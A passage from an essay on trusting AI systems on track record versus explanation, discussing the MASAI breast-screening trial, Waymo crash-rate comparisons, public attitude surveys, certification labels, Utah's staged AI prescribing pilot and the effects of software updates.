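By this argument, a reliable process is better than a lucky one, but that leaves open how reliable a chemotherapy program has to be. The program's reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose the program is right for 98% of adults but only 70% of those with kidney disease. A doctor treating someone with mildly impaired kidneys doesn't know which figure applies. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that justifies beliefs by the reliability of their source.

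Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability settles what to do. If a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop a blood infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another might wait for symptoms to protect the baby from side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons to fear black boxes. An explanation could help close the gap. If the warning depended on a fast heartbeat, and the nurse knew that the baby had just had a painful procedure, the doctor would have a reason to wait.

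### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence about AI in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or one supported by an AI called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

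Some cancers found by screening might never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them doesn't by itself show that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

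| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

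Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Hernström and colleagues found that many were small invasive tumours, and that the number of the least aggressive non-invasive cancers did not rise. This suggests that earlier detection helped some women, but the trial did not measure deaths.

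The MASAI trial only partly supports the view that a system can earn trust without explaining itself. Radiologists didn't need to know how Transpara calculated its scores, but on examinations scoring 8 or more, it marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks. No group had the scores without the marks, so the trial couldn't measure how much the marks contributed.

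The radiologists also overruled the AI often. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged at this level. The trial is strong evidence for having people check the AI, but much weaker evidence for an AI working alone.

Trust may also have grown from results during the trial. The AI group had 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use the AI, and perhaps trusted it more after seeing follow-up tests confirm its findings. But they didn't measure trust, and the difference between the two percentages may have been due to chance.

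Other trials have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%, and another Swedish study in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection by only about 4%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* says the benefit depends on the AI tool and how a clinic uses it. A hospital that uses different software or a different procedure therefore can't assume it will match MASAI's results.

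### Waymo's crash record

Evidence about driverless cars comes from comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. At intersections, vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that injured someone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes across all types.

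That analysis was Waymo's own. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a separate one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Waymo has since extended its own figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares the two analyses.

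| | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

Both analyses favour Waymo overall, but they disagree sharply about San Francisco and Austin. IIHS had few crashes to count in Austin. In San Francisco, the results may differ partly because the analyses count different crashes in different years, and partly because of the benchmark. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and its San Francisco benchmark is more than three times its Phoenix benchmark. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how humans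 would have driven on the same streets.

People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo's benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. The IIHS figure depends on its researchers' judgement of which Waymo crashes were reportable, but they would have had to overlook about two of every three reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal that of human drivers.

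Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often than those involving human drivers, partly because many driverless cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the crashes compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Exposing fewer people to crashes is a real benefit to society, but it doesn't protect someone sitting in the car.

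In the full IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars cause crashes by braking unexpectedly. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars. Compared only with newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

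The evidence is weakest for the worst crashes. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the distance its cars drove, and its cars had 3. Even if that benchmark is exactly right, a count that small is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

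These figures give a passenger good reason to expect a safe ride in a Waymo car in the cities where it has driven most. They don't apply to other conditions, since the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). They also don't apply to other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS says this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash.

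### What people say they want, and what changes their minds

Survey results differ on whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, high stakes also led them to put accuracy first.

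Citizens' juries reached a similar conclusion about medicine. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues gave two groups of 18 people in Britain five days to consider evidence. The jurors preferred accuracy to explainability in two medical scenarios. Someone having a stroke, for example, mainly needs the right diagnosis. In two scenarios outside medicine, the jurors gave explainability equal or greater weight, partly because people who know the reason for a decision can do better next time, as when a rejected job applicant improves a CV.

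A Danish survey had a different result. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 people to choose between hospital AI systems that differed in six ways. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices. Explainability accounted for 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and the other three features, including accuracy, 11.1% together. However, these weights depend on the options offered. If one system is only slightly more accurate than another, respondents can reasonably choose on other grounds. People may also assume that a hospital wouldn't use an inaccurate system.

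What people say they want can differ from what changes their trust. In Ríos-Díaz's study of 275 Spanish health professionals, explainability, familiarity with a system and agreement among colleagues each affected trust far more than stated accuracy did. Following colleagues makes sense if they have each checked the system against their own patients, but their agreement is no evidence if they are all following one another. Familiarity is a poor guide too, since doctors can use a system for a long time without learning how often it was wrong.

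A trial can give people good reason to trust a system, but their trust isn't warranted unless the trial's result influences it. This is a problem for the view that reliability is enough. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) answers the charge that preferring interpretable systems over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". It points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that an accurate system doesn't help anyone if clinicians don't use it. Hospitals can settle this by testing how well doctors do with each system.

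### Labels, staged supervision and similar cases

People already trust complicated machines because somebody competent has inspected them. *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"* (Petkovic, 2022) gives the example of air passengers, who rarely know how an autopilot works but know that planes are certified. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested whether a label could build similar trust in AI. In a survey of 302 people, labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. The paper also found, in 12 interviews, that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

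The survey shows that labels can raise trust, which is the goal in the adoption argument. Whether that trust is warranted depends on the inspectors. If a company can keep its label after an update that makes its software worse, the public will go on trusting the software for no good reason. Petkovic wants certifiers to use explanations as well as accuracy figures to catch systems that are right for the wrong reasons, which could benefit passengers and patients even if they never see the explanations.

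Regulators can also let a system earn independence gradually. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

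If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be alarming for chemotherapy. The scheme also depends on physicians checking the hundredth prescription as carefully as the first.

A third approach is to tell users how the system has done on cases like the one in front of them. This display worked best in the experiment with 272 people that Gurney and colleagues describe in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. Showing only the overall accuracy didn't help, though they say this is what people are most often told in practice. They also suggest that people learn when to rely on a system more through exposure than through explanation.

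The record on similar cases partly solves the generality problem, because a doctor can see that a program with 95% accuracy overall has been right for only 70% of patients like hers. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and a stricter definition leaves fewer cases. If the program was right for seven of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

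### Updates, unusual cases and people who are harmed

Software, unlike aspirin, changes after a trial. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results, published in January 2026, concern version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A developer can quickly run old mammograms through a new version, but this doesn't show how radiologists will respond to it. With self-driving cars, monitoring can miss a dangerous update for a long time. If an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, Waymo would expect about six in its next 271 million miles instead of three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

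Explanations can't replace retesting after an update, because the update may also change how faithfully they describe the system, but they could help engineers find problems sooner. If an updated car began to ignore cyclists when choosing its path, engineers might discover this by removing cyclists from recorded scenes and checking whether the planned path changed, long before enough people had been hurt to affect the accident statistics.

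Average results are also a poor guide to how well a system will work for an unusual patient. In MASAI, the AI group had more cancers detected overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The trial was too small to show whether this was chance. The researchers also had no data on ethnicity, so they couldn't compare ethnic groups. For a patient with a rare condition, there may be no relevant track record. An explanation might then be the only evidence that the AI has relied on something that doesn't apply to her, though nobody will have tested whether explanations are faithful in such cases either.

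Statistics are also a poor answer to someone a system has harmed. Even with 82% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars were still involved in about 180. Drugs are only partly comparable. Doctors often can't say why one patient had a rare side effect and another didn't, but they can warn patients of the risk and let them refuse the drug, while pedestrians have no chance to refuse the risk from self-driving cars.

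People injured by a self-driving car need the company to keep its data, find out what went wrong and tell them, even if the car produced no explanation while it was driving. A company that can't do this could still pay compensation, but it couldn't tell them whether it had fixed the fault.
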